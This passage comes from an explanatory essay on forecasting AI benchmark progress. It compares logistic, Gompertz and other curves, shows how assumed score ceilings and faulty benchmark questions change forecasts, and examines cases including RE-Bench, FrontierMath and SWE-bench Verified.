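There is also evidence that some jumps reflect gaps in the data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* notes that a single family usually has only three to five models, and finds that several abilities others had called emergent follow a smooth sigmoid when models from many families are combined. But a smooth metric doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked compute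 on individual questions better than accuracy did, but much less closely than the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. This is because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### The logistic curve near its ceiling

The logistic curve may look unrelated to the power laws that describe loss, but near its ceiling it turns into one. From the formula for s, the remaining error is

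1 − s = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x − m))).

Well past the midpoint, the exponential is much larger than 1, so the error is approximately exp(−k(x − m)). Since x is log₁₀ C, and writing M = 10^m for the compute at the midpoint, this becomes

1 − s ≈ (M/C)^(k/ln 10).

The remaining error therefore falls as a power of compute, with exponent k/ln 10, or 0.43k. With k = 1 and a midpoint of 10²⁵ FLOP, each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by about 0.37. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the approximate error is 5.0% and the exact error is 4.7%. The approximation is poor at the midpoint, where it gives 100% instead of 50%.

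In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used this property for ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. They modelled accuracy as the product of two logistic curves, one for compute and one for data, partly because the result approximates a sum of power laws like Chinchilla's. They estimated an exponent of 0.154 for compute, which means that halving the remaining error would take about 90 times the compute if the data term is ignored.

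Some papers write the whole logistic curve in terms of powers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the share of problems solved during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Their curve contains the factor

1 / (1 + (M/C)^B),

which is the same logistic curve with B = k/ln 10. They preferred it to a pure power law because its fits were more stable.

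Near chance level, the score is approximately (C/M)^(k/ln 10). Because the logistic curve is symmetric, the score grows there as the same power of compute by which the gap to the ceiling later shrinks. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to weak models therefore assumes that the way scores rise from chance level also determines how they approach the ceiling.

### The Gompertz curve

Krajewski and colleagues dropped this symmetry. They applied a power law to the logarithm of the normalised score:

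−ln s = A / C^a.

The exact-match formula has the same form. If the loss per token ℓ is proportional to 1/C^a, then −ln s = nℓ is too, and the answer length n changes only A.

Substituting C = 10^x and solving for s gives

s = exp(−exp(−c(x − x₀))),

where c = a ln 10 and x₀ = log₁₀(A)/a. This is the Gompertz curve, another sigmoid. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives it from the power law for loss and suggests it as the reason that benchmark scores look S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis.

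The Gompertz curve starts to slow 37% of the way from chance to the ceiling, while the logistic curve keeps accelerating until 50%. If s is the fraction of that distance covered, the logistic curve rises at a rate of k·s·(1 − s) per order of magnitude, which is greatest at s = 0.5. The Gompertz curve rises at a rate of c·s·(−ln s), which is greatest when the derivative of s·(−ln s), or −ln s − 1, is zero. This happens at s = 1/e, or about 0.37.

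Near the ceiling, −ln s is close to 1 − s, so the remaining error on the Gompertz curve also follows a power law, with exponent a. Near chance level, the Gompertz curve is much flatter than the logistic curve. In the table of ten-token answers, which follows a Gompertz curve, cutting compute from 10²³ to 10²² FLOP divides the score by 55. A logistic curve doesn't collapse this way, because each tenfold cut in compute near chance level divides the score by roughly the same factor.

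The exact-match argument supports the Gompertz curve only for tests where the model writes an answer. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues use the formula simply because it fits.

### One benchmark, three forecasts

Suppose a benchmark has a chance level of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, and models score 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 70% at 10²⁵. How much compute will a model need to score 95%?

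The straight-line calculation uses the scores themselves. The line rises by 20 points per order of magnitude of compute, so the 45-point rise from 50% to 95% takes 45/20 = 2.25 orders of magnitude, and the line reaches 95% at 10^26.25 FLOP.

On a logistic curve, the logit of the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The logit is 0 at a score of 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.94 at 95%. Since going from 50% to 70% takes one order of magnitude of compute, going from 50% to 95% takes 2.94/0.85 = 3.5 orders of magnitude, and the score reaches 95% at 10^27.5 FLOP.

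The transformation −ln(−ln s) turns the Gompertz curve into the straight line c(x − x₀). The transformed score is 0.37 at 50%, 1.03 at 70% and 2.97 at 95%. The distance from 50% to 95% is 2.60 and the slope is 0.66 per order of magnitude of compute, so the rise takes 3.9 orders of magnitude and the curve reaches 95% at 10^27.9 FLOP.

The logistic forecast requires 17 times as much compute as the straight line, and the Gompertz forecast requires 2.8 times as much as the logistic. All three curves pass exactly through both data points.

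| Training compute (FLOP) | Straight line | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10% | 15.5% | 7.3% |
| 10²³ | 30% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10²⁵ | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10²⁶ | 90% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| 10²⁷ | 110% | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| 10²⁸ | 130% | 96.7% | 95.3% |

How much the choice of curve matters depends on the target score. For a score of 80%, the three forecasts are 10^25.5, 10^25.6 and 10^25.7 FLOP, a negligible difference if a model's compute is uncertain by a factor of two. For 99%, the logistic curve gives 10^29.4 FLOP and the Gompertz curve gives 10^30.4, almost ten times as much.

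### Can the fit decide?

A forecaster could, in principle, fit several curves and keep the one closest to the data. *EdgeBench* did this with five curves, using its agents' average scores over periods of 12, 28 and 72 hours. Two of them, the probit and the Weibull, haven't appeared here yet. The probit curve is the cumulative form of the bell curve and is symmetric like the logistic. The Weibull curve reverses the asymmetry of the Gompertz, starting slowly and finishing fast. The table's middle columns come from the formulas and the invented benchmark above, and the last column gives the typical distance between *EdgeBench*'s curves and its data.

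| Curve | Steepest at | Compute for 95% in the example (FLOP) | Fit error in *EdgeBench* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% | 10^27.48 | 0.390 |
| Probit | 50% | 10^27.14 | 0.398 |
| Gompertz | 37% | 10^27.92 | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 63% | 10^26.65 | 0.404 |
| Straight line | No bend | 10^26.25 | 0.717 |

The straight line fits clearly worse, but it has only two adjustable parameters, while the others have three. The four sigmoids are practically tied, with errors that differ by 0.014 points, yet in the example the Weibull and Gompertz forecasts differ by a factor of 18 in compute. *EdgeBench* also estimated the ceiling separately for each curve, which makes a tie more likely because a different ceiling can compensate for a different shape.

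Other comparisons point the same way. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), which also plots scores against the logarithm of time, fitted a logistic curve and a straight line to early results and used them to predict later ones. The logistic curve had an average error of 2.50 points, compared with 2.83 for the straight line, and did better in eight of ten categories. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both shapes matched scores well over the range of reinforcement-learning compute used for fitting, but which one extrapolated better depended on the training run and the benchmark. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) allowed for this uncertainty by repeating its analysis of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with an asymmetric version of the logistic curve.

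Data from small models would do more to distinguish the logistic and Gompertz curves than more data near the ceiling. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the two curves in the example differ by 1.3 points. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone gives a score of 84% a standard error of 1.6 points, so one model there can't distinguish them. At 10²² FLOP, the gap is 8.2 points, or about five standard errors. However, thresholds and misread question formats distort small models' scores the most. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs close to chance, and Khatri and colleagues left out the earliest part of training, because the fits were more stable without them. Such exclusions make a curve easier to fit but remove much of the evidence about which curve is right.

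## How much does the assumed ceiling change the forecast?

The invented benchmark used to compare the curves had a ceiling of 100%. On a real test the highest attainable score may be lower, for instance because some answer keys are wrong, and a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling has to assume one. That assumption can change a forecast as much as the choice of curve does. With a lower assumed ceiling, models are forecast to reach any given score later but to get close to the ceiling sooner.

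### Three ceilings for the same two scores

Suppose again that models score 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 70% at 10²⁵, on a test with a chance level of 0%. The table shows three logistic curves that pass exactly through both points, each with a different ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | Slope k | Compute for a raw score of 80% (FLOP) | Compute for 95% of the ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 10^25.6 | 10^27.5 |
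| 90% | 1.03 | 10^25.8 | 10^26.6 |
| 85% | 1.18 | 10^26.0 | 10^26.2 |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 85% multiplies the compute needed for a score of 80% by 2.5. It also lowers the raw score that counts as saturation, 95% of the ceiling, from 95% to 81%. The compute needed to reach saturation falls by a factor of about 20, slightly more than the factor of 17 between the straight line and the logistic curve in the earlier comparison. A forecast of early saturation can therefore come from a pessimistic assumption about the test's ceiling.

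The two targets move in opposite directions because of how the ceiling affects the logit. With a chance level of 0% and a ceiling of A, the logit of a raw score p is ln(p/(A − p)). Lowering A from 100% to 85% reduces the gap between each model's score and the ceiling by 15 points. The stronger model's gap halves from 30 points to 15, which raises its logit from 0.85 to 1.54. The weaker model's gap shrinks from 50 points to 35, which raises its logit only from 0 to 0.36. The line through the two logits is therefore higher and steeper.

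The logit of 95% of the ceiling is always ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the higher and steeper line produced by lowering the ceiling from 100% to 85% reaches it with less compute. Reaching a raw score of 80% takes more compute, because the logit of 80% doubles from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(80/5) = 2.77. The gap between the stronger model's logit and this target grows by a factor of 2.3, from 0.54 to 1.23, while the slope increases by only 40%.

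In raw scores, the curve with the lower ceiling has to bend more sharply. At score p, a curve with ceiling A rises at k·p·(1 − p/A) points per order of magnitude of compute. At a score of 50%, the rate is 24 points with a ceiling of 85% and 21 points with a ceiling of 100%. At a score of 80%, it is 6 points with the lower ceiling and 14 with the higher one.

The delay is much longer when the ceiling is close to the target. With the same two models, a score of 90% takes 10^26.6 FLOP if the ceiling is 100%. A ceiling of 95% multiplies the required compute by 2.6, and a ceiling of 92% multiplies it by about 13. If the ceiling is 90%, no amount of compute is enough.

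These effects are easy to miss on a graph of normalised scores because the top of the axis is always 1. Finnveden's 90% and 95% milestones, for example, were fractions of the ceilings he had guessed. If his guesses were too high, the same GPT-3 scores should have led him to forecast saturation with less compute.

### What weak models reveal about the ceiling

The models in this example had already covered at least half the distance to the ceiling. Scores from much weaker models hardly depend on the ceiling, so they can't reveal it. With a chance level of 0%, the logistic curve for raw scores is

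p = A / (1 + exp(−k(x − m))).

Far below the midpoint, the exponential is much larger than 1, so

p ≈ A·exp(k(x − m)) = [A·exp(−km)]·exp(kx).

The rate at which scores grow with x determines k, and their overall level determines the product in square brackets. But many combinations of A and m give the same product. If A doubles, exp(−km) has to halve, which happens when m increases by ln 2/k. With k = 1.5, that increase is 0.46 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.9 in compute. A test with twice the ceiling and a midpoint at 2.9 times the compute would therefore produce the same early scores.

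The next table compares two curves, both calculated with the exact formula and k = 1.5. One has a ceiling of 45% and a midpoint at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint at 10^25.46 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with a 45% ceiling | Score with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.49% | 0.50% |
| 10²³ | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 10²⁴ | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| 10²⁵ | 22.5% | 30.0% |
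| 10²⁶ | 36.8% | 62.2% |
| 10²⁷ | 42.9% | 81.9% |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves differ by 0.8 points. A score at that level has a standard error of 1.3 points on a 500-question test, and the test would need more than 4,000 questions for the gap to be twice the standard error. Guessing makes the curves harder to tell apart. If the same normalised scores came from a four-option test, the gap would shrink to 0.6 raw points and the standard error would grow to 2.1. The curves would be easy to tell apart with a 10²⁵ FLOP model, but that model would already be at the midpoint of the lower curve.

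A mathematician could object that three exact scores are enough to find the three unknowns of a logistic curve, however weak the models are. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* accepts this. For scores p₁, p₂ and p₃ at equal steps of x, the ceiling is given by

1/A = (1/(p₁p₃) − 1/p₂²) / (1/p₁ + 1/p₃ − 2/p₂).

But small errors in the scores can change the answer a lot. The first three scores on the lower curve are 0.4944%, 2.1342% and 8.2091%, and the formula correctly returns a ceiling of 45%. Rounding them to 0.5%, 2.1% and 8.2% changes the answer to 68%.

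Exact scores help only if the curve really is logistic, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, showed. They started from the rate at which a logistic curve rises,

dp/dx = k·p·(1 − p/A).

The factor in brackets slows the growth. When p is 2% of the ceiling, the factor is 0.98, and the curve is almost a pure exponential. Sandberg and colleagues replaced it with a factor that stays at exactly 1 until p reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line to 0. The resulting curve is still a sigmoid, but it is exactly exponential below half the ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements in that range would give no information about A.

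Something similar could happen on a benchmark if different obstacles limit models on easy and hard questions. Scores on the easy questions then wouldn't show where progress will slow. A logistic curve fitted to those scores would still produce a ceiling, but the ceiling would come from the assumed formula rather than the data.

For a test scored in percentages, knowledge from outside the fit limits how much the assumed ceiling can change the forecast. Suppose that a forecaster has only weak models, with k = 1.5, but is confident that the ceiling lies between 85% and 100%. Assuming a ceiling of 85% instead of 100% lowers the midpoint by ln(100/85)/1.5, or 0.11 orders of magnitude. Reaching 95% of the ceiling then takes 22% less compute, a small change compared with the factor of 20 in the opening example. The choice of ceiling still matters a lot for forecasting a high raw score, because reaching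 80% takes 6.5 times as much compute with the lower ceiling as with the higher one.

### Errors in fitted ceilings

A forecaster could instead estimate the ceiling from the data. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from quantities that grow over time, such as sales or infections. The algebra is the same, with time in place of the logarithm of compute.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data. They concluded that, at a 90% confidence level, the uncertainty in the ceiling is less than 20% if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, repeated the result with a confidence level of 95%.

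A margin of 20% is very wide for a benchmark, though it would be good enough for many sales forecasts. Around a fitted ceiling of 85%, it runs from 68% to 102%. That range includes all three ceilings in the opening example, so the compute needed for saturation remains uncertain by a factor of 20. The accuracy condition is also hard to meet with models from different developers. DeepSeek-V2 used much less compute than GPT-4 but outscored it on GPQA Diamond, a deviation of far more than 10% of either score.

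Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis, who by his own estimate had fitted at least 15,000 curves, warned that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, he fitted each data set several times with different weights on the points and kept the highest ceiling, within reason. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years, though by his own figures this was within the expected error. His correction relies on judgement, and its size depends on which weights the forecaster tries.

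Sandberg and colleagues found the same tendency in the timing of the midpoint. They simulated an outbreak of a contagious disease and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the outbreak reached its actual midpoint, the fitted midpoint stayed close to the day of the forecast. They also cite a sensitivity analysis of a growth model by Daly and colleagues, in which early data determined the growth rate but hardly constrained the ceiling. After the midpoint, new data determined the ceiling but added little information about the growth rate.

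Real forecasts have failed in this way. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, the number of cases was at least ten times higher. Later waves of infection broke the assumption of a single S-curve, so such failures aren't purely statistical. A benchmark with fixed questions is easier to forecast in one respect, because its ceiling doesn't move as models improve.

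How much of the curve a forecaster needs to see depends on the precision required. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) gives a much stricter rule than Debecker and Modis. It calls a model of how a drug's effect depends on its dose a poor fit unless the data reach at least 95% of the maximum effect, a rule based on first-hand experience of fitting such models. A benchmark forecaster who waited for 95% of the ceiling would have little saturation left to forecast. The post also cites a simulation by the researcher Constance Crozier, who drew noisy points from a known S-curve and refitted it as more points became available. Her early estimates of the plateau were badly wrong, the fit was still off in the steep middle part, and she recovered the right curve only once the points had begun to level off.

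Forecasters can instead estimate the ceiling from something other than the trend. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives the example of an epidemic, which can't infect more people than the population contains. For a benchmark, forecasters can check how many of the questions have correct, unambiguous answers. They would then no longer have to infer the ceiling from scores far below it. But even if they knew the ceiling exactly, they would still be uncertain about how scores approach it, as the logistic and Gompertz curves showed.

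### The ceiling of RE-Bench

An assumed ceiling was publicly disputed in 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when AI systems would match an AI company's best engineers at coding while working much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods began with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. They fitted a logistic curve to the highest score achieved by each date and extrapolated it. The horizontal axis was time, so the curve combined the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and every other source of progress.

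RE-Bench has no obvious maximum, because a score of 1 matches METR's reference solution and better solutions score higher. On the five tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic used, the median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result was about 0.6, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with several attempts at each task. Lifland and Jurkovic set "saturation" at 1.5, which they estimated to be about the average score of the best human on each task.

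They fixed the bottom of the curve at 0 but treated its ceiling as uncertain, normally distributed around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The resulting curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved this date by around half a year, which they considered a small change to the forecast.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected that this test covered only ceilings well above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the target of 1.5. titotal also fitted a logistic curve to the same scores without fixing the ceiling, and it levelled off close to the scores that models had already reached. titotal didn't believe that result either, and offered it as evidence that the data couldn't determine the ceiling. One would also expect such a result from Modis's warning about low ceilings.

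The forecasters saw no reason to give weight to the free fit, since the reference solutions had shown that a score of 1.0 was possible. They were right to use this knowledge. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* adds that the remark about half a year was meant to apply only within the range they had tested, and in December 2025 they added that qualification to the forecast.

The reference solutions still leave a choice between ceilings of, say, 1.6 and 2.0. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the best score on a similar benchmark doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 in one year. These scores are invented, so the differences between the rows matter more than the dates.

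| Assumed ceiling | Years from a score of 0.6 to 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 2.00 | 2.2 |
| 1.75 | 2.6 |
| 1.67 | 2.9 |
| 1.55 | 4.0 |
| 1.50 or lower | Never |

Lowering the ceiling from 2.00 to 1.75 adds a little under half a year to the forecast, in line with what Lifland and Jurkovic reported. Lowering it by another 0.20, to 1.55, adds well over a year. Their result holds for the ceilings they tried, but the forecast is much more sensitive to the ceiling just below that range.

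Lifland and Jurkovic averaged the midpoints of the ceiling estimates in the RE-Bench paper and got 1.67. They used that figure to check that a score of 1.5 was achievable, but centred the ceiling of their curve on 2.0. Their normal distribution for the ceiling puts about 91% of the probability above 1.67 and about 2% below 1.5, where the benchmark would never saturate by their definition. They cautioned that the interval around their curve reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, not their full beliefs about the date.

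The dispute over the curve had a limited effect on the main forecast of *AI 2027*. titotal found that the simulation code didn't use the logistic fit, and instead took saturation dates that each forecaster had chosen. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The forecasters replied that they had adjusted the fit by judgement, and conceded that the write-up could have made this clearer. One adjustment was for the first three months of 2025, in which METR had reported no new record on RE-Bench. The median forecast on Metaculus, a site that collects predictions, was that an AI system would first score 1.5 on RE-Bench on 30 July 2027, which was later than the date the curve gave.

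## What is the highest score a benchmark allows?

RE-Bench has no fixed maximum score, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to estimate how good a solution could get. Most benchmarks have fixed questions and an answer key, so a forecaster can estimate how many questions a perfect model would get right. The usual estimates are 100%, a human score plus a margin, or 100% minus the share of faulty questions. The choice can matter a lot, because auditors have found faults in more than 40% of the problems on one prominent benchmark. But models also pass some faulty questions, so subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% doesn't give the exact ceiling.

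### Assuming 100%

Setting the ceiling at 100% assumes that every question has a correct answer, that the key contains it, and that the grader accepts it. These assumptions nearly hold when a program generates the questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older benchmarks and found no faults in two logic tests of this kind, with 200 questions each. They found faults in 10% of their sample from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. In one SVAMP problem, there are 14 bags of cookies, the question is how many bags there are, and the official answer is 2.

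Assuming a ceiling of 100% causes errors mainly for high scores, because weak models' scores hardly depend on the ceiling. Suppose a test has a chance level of 0% and a true ceiling of 90%. A score of 85% has a logit of 2.83 with that ceiling, but 1.73 with a ceiling of 100%. A forecaster who assumes 100% will therefore underrate models that are close to the true ceiling, and will mistake the plateau at 90% for a slowdown in progress.

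### A human score plus a margin

Where Finnveden had human scores, he set his ceilings about 5% above them, which assumes that the people who took the test came close to the best possible result. An advantage of using human scores is that people lose marks on faulty questions too, so the scores reflect some of the faults without anyone having to look for them. But they also reflect people's own mistakes and gaps in knowledge, which don't limit a model.

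The ceiling also depends on whose score the forecaster uses. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which teams of people attempted a small subset of them. The average team solved 19% of these problems, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. Adding five points gives a ceiling of 24% for the average team or 40% for the teams combined. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22% on the same problems, which is already more than 90% of the lower ceiling.

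Both ceilings would have been far too low for the benchmark as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3. The comparison is rough because the competition used an unrepresentative subset of the benchmark. Human scores can be a sensible guide to the ceiling when nearly everyone can do the task, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. They can be too low on a test that covers many branches of mathematics, because a model may know all of them and no person does.

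### Counting the faulty questions

The remaining method is to audit a sample of questions, estimate the share that are faulty, and subtract that share from 100%. This relies on three assumptions, each of which has failed in practice: that the auditors found all the faults, that the sample represents the whole test, and that a model always fails a faulty question.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) audited MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They drew 100 questions at random from each subject, and 14 experts reviewed all 5,700. The experts first checked whether each question and its options were clear. They then looked for the correct answer, tracing the question to its original source where they could, and recorded whether no option was right, several were right, or the answer key was wrong.

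More than 9% of the 5,700 questions were faulty. Because the subjects differ in size, the estimate for all of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%, which gives a ceiling of 93.5%. Error rates vary widely between subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, and about a third had a wrong answer key. A forecaster who fits a separate curve to each of MMLU's 57 subjects would therefore need a separate ceiling for each one.

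Experts also disagree about what counts as a fault. Gema and colleagues measured how well three annotators agreed on whether a question was faulty at all, using a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

Vendrow and colleagues used a method that required less manual checking. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand only if at least one model's answer differed from the key. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong keys to produce what they call "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. Of the 300 SVAMP questions they sampled, they removed 27 and corrected three. In the reading-comprehension tests, they found problems with up to 30% of the questions, mostly because the key left out some correct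 answers.

This method gives a lower bound on the error rate. If every model reads an ambiguous question the way its author did, all of them match the key and nobody inspects the question. Such faults barely affect the ceiling, since models pass these questions anyway. Missed faults are more serious in very hard tests, where even experts struggle to check the answers.

Some audits cover only part of a benchmark. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the official answers to these questions. FutureHouse didn't check the exam's other subjects, so this figure can't set a ceiling for them.

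### The case of FrontierMath Tier 4

Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate have risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) says the estimate was 7% when the benchmark was released. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%.

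Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, two public and 48 private. Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. If all 19 were private, they made up 40% of the private set. Epoch AI also uses 40% as the original Tier 4's error rate in its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index rescales old Tier 4 scores so that 60%, the highest possible score, becomes 1.

The effect of this rescaling is large. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents a system of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a blind test in May 2026, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves and the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, or 48%, a record at the time. Guessing earns practically nothing on FrontierMath, so the normalised score is just the raw score divided by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the logit is

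ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08,

and with a ceiling of 60% the normalised score is 0.48/0.60 = 0.80, so the logit becomes

ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39.

With the same 23 answers, the system is just below the midpoint of the curve in one case and four-fifths of the way to the top in the other. On a logistic curve with k = 1, this difference corresponds to about 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute.

The ceiling also affects the measured gaps between systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% without the agent system, which is a logit of −1.45 with a ceiling of 100% and −0.77 with a ceiling of 60%. The agent system adds 1.37 to the logit with the 100% ceiling and 2.16 with the 60% ceiling. A forecaster who corrected the ceiling from 100% to 60% would therefore see both a higher level and faster progress.

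The 80% figure assumes that all 23 solved problems were sound. If two of them were faulty and the system happened to match their answer keys, it solved 21 of the 29 sound problems, or 72%, which lowers its logit from 1.39 to 0.97.

Scores on the corrected Tier 4 have been much higher. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post that relays Epoch AI's results, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. It gives the leader in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, a score of 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the model of that name, or 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. The corrected set therefore has a ceiling of at least 98%, so the usual assumption of 100% is now a good one.

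These newer scores can't be compared directly with 48%, because both the models and the problems had changed. OpenAI's result is also harder to interpret because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems, along with their solutions. There is no clear sign that this access helped an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. It solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, but on Tiers 1 to 3 it solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the rest.

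The audit also undermined Epoch AI's October 2025 projection that models would reach 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's index now uses an error rate of 43% for the original Tiers 1 to 3, which puts their ceiling at 57%. If that ceiling is right, no model could have reached 70% on the original problems.

The 57% figure may not have been a strict limit. By the time of the projection, Epoch AI had recorded at least one correct answer to each of 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which is also 57%. The later corrections imply that between 162 and 172 of the private problems had been sound. So either models had together solved nearly every sound problem, or Epoch AI later corrected or removed some of the 165. The second explanation seems more likely, since the best single run had solved only 29%. Some corrections may also have clarified a problem without changing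 its answer, in which case a model could have earned the point before the correction.

### Scores above the supposed ceiling

If models always failed faulty questions, no score could exceed 100% minus the error rate. The table compares that limit with scores that models have reached. It includes SWE-bench Pro, a programming test that OpenAI audited twice, once with AI agents and once with software engineers.

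| Test | Faulty questions | 100% minus faults | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, virology | 57% | 43% | 60% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| SVAMP | 10% | 90% | 94% (average of many models) |
| FrontierMath, original Tier 4 | 40% | 60% | 48% (May 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents' count | 27.4% | 72.6% | 80.3% (best model) |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers' count | 34.1% | 65.9% | 80.3% (best model) |

Only the FrontierMath score is below the limit. In virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 91% of the sound questions correctly, earning about 39 of 100 points. Its other 21 points must have come from the 57 faulty questions, so it was marked correct on about 37% of them. On SVAMP, the average model made 18.8 errors on the original 300 questions and 4.3 on the cleaned set, so it made 14 or 15 errors on the 30 faulty questions and was marked correct on about half of them.

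A better formula for the ceiling includes these passes. If e is the share of faulty questions and q is the share of them that a model which never fails a sound question would pass, then

ceiling = (1 − e) + e·q.

Subtracting the error rate from 100% is the same as setting q = 0. For virology, with e = 0.57 and q = 0.37, the formula gives 64% instead of 43%. For all of MMLU, with e = 0.065 and pure guessing among four options (q = 0.25), it gives 95.1% instead of 93.5%.

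Guessing is the simplest way to pass a faulty multiple-choice question. A forecaster can account for guessing by rescaling the scores for chance before dividing by 1 − e, which gives the same ceiling as setting q to the chance level. In virology, however, 37% is well above chance. Some of the faulty questions had several correct options, including the one in the answer key, and others were unclear but had a likely reading.

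Memorisation is harder to account for. Gema and colleagues found that some models did as well or better on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. A model that reasons correctly should not reproduce a wrong answer key, so they suggest that the models may have seen these questions and their official answers in training. The audits of programming tests show that benchmarks built from public material are especially prone to this.

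### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from the histories of real software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Progress had slowed by early 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. In one task, for example, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, so an otherwise correct solution fails if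 it gives the function another name.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model often failed. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty, which gives a ceiling of 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% would then be 97% of the ceiling, and the slowdown would be what one expects near the top of an S-curve.

Yet OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the audit. If all 31 were among the 82, the ceiling for that model was at least 89.8%. One of these tasks, from the Django project, required a parameter called edit_only, which wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django's developers had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed three models from different companies and got all of them to reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions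 from memory.

### SWE-bench Pro

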